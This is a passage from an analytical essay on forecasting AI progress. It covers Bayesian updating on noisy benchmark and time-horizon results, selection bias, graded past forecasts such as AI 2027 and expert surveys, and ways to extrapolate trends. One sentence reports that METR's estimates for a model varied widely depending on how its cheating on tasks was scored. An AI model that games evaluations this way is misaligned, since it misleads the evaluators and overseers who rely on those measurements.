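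*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the frontier progress on benchmarks had depended on more expensive models, but that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. If long runs followed the same pattern, the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof would fall from $6.5 million to between $65,000 and $260,000 in two years, and spending 100 times as much would bring a result forward by two to three years. An expensive demonstration could then preview what ordinary customers will be able to afford, but it would exaggerate what they can do now. Benchmark questions are much smaller than these projects, however, so the cost of long runs may fall at a different rate.

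To separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same task and harness at two budgets, one ten times the other. If the newer model did better at both budgets, the gain would come from the model itself. If the older model caught up at the larger budget, a budget increase alone could have produced the reported result. The budgets should be set in tokens, because a fixed number of dollars buys more tokens when prices fall.

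Fermat is no longer a clean test for future models because they may train on the proof Anthropic published. Researchers could instead give Prove2Me to models trained before August 2026. Minecraft would be much cheaper, and using a new random world for each run would prevent agents from memorising the map. At $1,040 per run, testing five models 20 times each would cost about $104,000, less than the Bun port.

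## How forecasters should weigh dissenting evidence

A forecaster who expects steady growth will keep meeting results that don't fit, such as the best score of 12% on GDPx or a Millennium Prize result more than a year earlier than Noam Brown expected. Someone who dismisses them all will miss a real change, and someone who rewrites the forecast after every headline will mostly be following noise. How far a result should move a forecast depends on the answers to five questions:

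1. How probable was the result under each hypothesis?
2. Does it measure the thing being forecast?
3. How noisy is the measurement?
4. Who chose to publish it, and out of how many attempts?
5. Does it repeat evidence that the forecaster has already counted?

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. However dramatic a result is, if it is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

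The rule also lets us infer how strongly a forecaster weighed evidence from how much their forecast changed. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of scientific results produced with AI. His odds rose from 1 to about 1.9, so if those results alone changed his mind, he considered them nearly twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

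### How noise changes the verdict

Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to go through 1.5 doublings in seven months if growth is steady, and 0.4 if it is slow. The forecaster starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of steady growth, a probability of 75%. The measured growth is then 0.4 doublings, exactly as expected under slow growth.

If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the likelihood ratio for steady growth is

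exp(−(1.5 − 0.4)² / (2*σ*²))

With noise of half a doubling, the ratio is 0.089. The odds fall from 3 to 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

| Noise (*σ*) in doublings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 72% |

The same observation can therefore make steady growth unlikely or leave it the most likely explanation. If METR's usual error bars, a factor of two in either direction, are 95% intervals, the standard error of one time horizon is about half a doubling. Growth is the difference between two horizons, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is about 0.7 doublings. Errors that affect both models, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task takes humans, partly cancel, which reduces this figure.

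As in the example, the 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's records grew by about 0.4 doublings in seven months, but a five-point change in one success rate would have added more than one doubling. A forecaster who starts out 75% confident in steady growth should therefore still favour it after seeing that figure.

Few reports state their statistical uncertainty as clearly as *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compares AI forecasting systems with professional human forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the *p*-value was 0.935, meaning that a gap at least this large would be very common even if the two groups were equally good. Reporting only the winner would have suggested a human advantage that the data cannot establish.

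A statistical error bar doesn't cover the risk of measuring the wrong thing. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, differed by 4.6 doublings depending on how it scored cheating. Forecasters can allow for this risk by giving some probability to the result being irrelevant. Suppose the measurement has a 30% chance of having nothing to do with the growth being forecast, in which case any value from −1 to 3 doublings was equally likely. Even with noise of only half a doubling, the probability of steady growth then falls to 37% instead of 21%.

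Surprising successes need the same treatment. If the rival hypothesis predicted 2.6 doublings and the forecaster observed 2.6, every number in the table would be the same.

### Selection and double counting

Forecasters see a selected sample of results because companies announce successes and critics collect failures. Suppose a strong agent completes 30% of large software projects and a weak one completes 10%. On a project chosen in advance, success is three times as likely with the strong agent. But if a company tries 20 projects and announces the best result, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% with the strong agent and 88% with the weak one. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.14, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of which agent the company has.

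A critic who tries 20 tasks and posts one failure provides even less evidence, since both agents would almost certainly fail at least once. In either case, the forecaster doesn't know how many attempts were made.

Selection matters less for feats that a weak agent would almost never manage. If a strong agent succeeds at a hard proof 5% of the time and a weak one 0.1% of the time, a single success has a likelihood ratio of 50. Picking the best of 20 attempts only reduces the ratio to 32. The Fermat proof is therefore still strong evidence of what agents can do at their best, whatever else Anthropic tried, though it is little help in estimating their usual success rate.

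Records of past forecasts have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 public predictions about AI that it describes as the loudest. By 4 September, five had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic about how quickly AI would progress, including the claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list like this would contain many overoptimistic ones even if most forecasters were too cautious.

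Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from broader groups over 18 months and reached the opposite conclusion. Experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and the overoptimistic forecasts came mainly from leaders of AI companies. Todd's questions lean towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where progress was fast. He notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by 2026.

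Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose a second test also shows 0.4 doublings, and both tests have noise of one doubling. The second result lowers the probability of steady growth from 62% to 47% if the tests' errors are independent, but only to about 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both tests use the same models and similar tasks.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 overlap in this way. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November and the proof passed all the main ones, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised it. The original proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, and thezvi reports that Anthropic has since cut it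 to 76,000.

This proof and the Navier–Stokes one came from different companies and concern different problems, so the second is additional evidence. But a second major proof that autumn is much less surprising than the first to a forecaster who has already accepted that AI's mathematical ability rose sharply in 2026. It should change a forecast about mathematics less than the first did, and a forecast about office work much less still.

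### Forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. About six years before ChatGPT's rise, 352 AI researchers predicted in a survey when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts as a whole "just right".

Later forecasts did worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included the language-model benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models later reached, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three. But better language models raised all three scores, so the misses are closer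 to one large error than to three separate ones.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found more balanced results in a survey of 421 people about that year's progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
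| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Many of these respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half predicted the benchmarks about as well as the people who expected such machines later. A good record over one year therefore doesn't show who is right about the next ten, because people who agree on test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean.

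The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was too cautious about coding. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in the comments that this meant five of 15 problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of the 15 about once in 20 attempts at the set, so this result alone was good but not conclusive evidence. Todd gives the best score for the end of 2025 as 53%, which makes luck a much less likely explanation.

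The panel's next forecast of time horizons was also too low, apparently because it followed METR's long-run trend. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. Doubling every four months would have given a forecast of more than six hours, and Todd predicted six.

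METR added Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as four hours. By May, the model had nearly met the panel's December forecast on the lower figure and had already beaten it on the higher one.

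### Mathematics, silent reasoning and AI 2027

Few people expected AI to do so well at research mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium type was about 2054. Expectations had risen considerably by 2025, when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. At a constant yearly rate, that implies a chance of about 6% in the first year. An event with a 6% chance would not discredit the forecasts on its own, but this one fits a pattern of forecasts that were too low.

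The forecast in *Think Fast*, a study of how well models solve problems without writing out intermediate steps, also soon turned out to be too low. It used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon for this kind of reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end exceeds the 2028 forecast, and the middle of the range reaches the 2030 forecast.

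Astra solved nearly everything on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so its time horizon was poorly defined. The real tasks in the main set gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks, and assuming that Astra failed them all, reduced this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its success barely varied reduced it to nine minutes. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so a forecaster can be confident that it improved a great deal, but not that its horizon grew fivefold rather than twofold.

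The *AI 2027* scenario is the best-known forecast that was too fast. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), its authors compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The results varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%.
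- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- AI's contribution to the speed of software research was well behind schedule.
- METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the result to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. AI Futures Project considers that average less informative. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70% to 90%.

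Small differences in pace compound. If a scenario expects ten doublings and progress runs at 70% of that pace, only seven occur, and the forecast is eight times too high. *AI 2027* can therefore be one of the more accurate forecasts of pace and still badly overestimate the length of task that agents can complete.

Trend extrapolation did well at predicting AI's own forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people who extended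 the existing trend had long expected this in 2026 or 2027. Wilson's summer results are also consistent with parity, since people and AI were too close to separate.

The faster growth that began in 2024 caused most of the recent misses. Forecasters who now use the faster trend have already corrected for it, so adding a fixed correction to every new forecast would be a mistake.

### How rare large jumps are

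A forecaster might also worry about a sudden leap that no trend could predict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines how often such leaps occur in technology generally. It measures a jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on measures people care about, and AI Impacts had verified only around five. It saw no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it considered the question open.

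That finding is limited because AI Impacts had not finished its investigation and used judgement to decide how each earlier trend would have continued. It also left out measures that rise from zero for the first time, as the number of Millennium problems solved by AI did in 2026. It does not count a feedback loop as a jump in the strict sense, even if the result soon looked like one, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last.

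The ten-year threshold matters most for AI. If the time horizon doubles every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, a millionfold increase. No result in 2026 came close to that. Brown's estimate that a Millennium proof would arrive around 2028 was off by less than three years, too little to count as a large jump. The low base rate is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will go from day-long to century-long tasks overnight, but it has almost no bearing on whether a model could be three times better than the trend predicted.

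### Keep the trend, mix several or forecast by task

The simplest policy is to extend the current trend until it clearly breaks. This works best over short periods, when spending and computing are still growing and each new measurement is noisy. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker writes that most people are suspicious of this approach at first and adopt it only after noticing that the lines are more accurate than their own guesses.

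In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the past year's faster growth would last or return to the older rate, so he often hedged by forecasting about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. The table applies the same hedge to a forecast for September 2027, starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026.

| Forecast | If doubling takes 110 days (400 hours) | If doubling takes seven months (130 hours) |
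|---|---|---|
| Keep the fast trend: 400 hours | Correct | 3 times too high |
| Halfway: 230 hours | 1.7 times too low | 1.7 times too high |

If the fast trend has a 75% chance of continuing, forecasting that it will continue gives an average error of 0.4 doublings, half that of the halfway forecast. The halfway forecast makes sense only if one large error would do much more damage than several small ones.

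Forecasters who keep to the trend will be slow to detect a break in it. If growth fell from the faster rate to the slower one, the gap between the old trend and the new one would take seven and a half months to reach one doubling, which is METR's usual error. Forecasters can also keep redefining what counts as a clear break, so they should write down a definition beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, does this by stating what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at about 6% and says it would have been better if the company had also made intermediate predictions, which outsiders could have checked long before the deadline.

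Forecasters can also keep several curves and give each a weight. This works best for forecasts years ahead, where a constant doubling time and a shrinking one give very different horizons. Forecasters should then update the weights by Bayes' rule as results come in. The forecaster in the example would move from 75% and 25% to 62% and 38% if the noise were one doubling.

Forecasters should publish the two curves separately. Averaging the doublings with weights of 75% and 25% gives a horizon of about 300 hours in September 2027, which neither curve predicts. A company would do better to plan separately for a horizon of 400 hours and one of 130.

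The AI Futures Project has moved its estimates in both directions, as this policy requires. It lengthened its timelines during 2025. Then, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were only slightly earlier.

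Forecasting each kind of task separately works best for decisions about particular work, provided the same test has produced at least two comparable scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated progress on software problems and underestimated it on cybersecurity, and a single index of AI capability would have hidden both errors. Becker informally suggests that such differences arise partly because pre-training improves nearly everything, while later training targets particular skills that companies choose. He also suspects that tests of agents increasingly resemble the tasks companies train them on, so the measured trend may be steeper than the trend for work in general.

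A separate forecast for a field with little data mostly reflects noise. Becker assumes that skills, including writing and research taste, improve at similar rates. On that assumption, a forecaster can take the level from the field's own test, borrow the growth rate from the general trend, and adjust that rate as the field's own results accumulate.

Forecasters should give a field's measured growth rate a weight of *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) and the general trend the remaining weight, where *τ* is how much growth rates really vary between fields and *σ* is the noise in this field's measurement. Suppose the general trend is 3.3 doublings a year, the rate for legal work appears to be only 1.3, and *τ* is half a doubling. If *σ* is one doubling, the legal result gets a weight of 20%, and the forecast for legal work is 2.9 doublings a year. If testing more models on the same tasks reduces *σ* to a quarter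 of a doubling, the weight rises to 80% and the forecast drops to 1.7.
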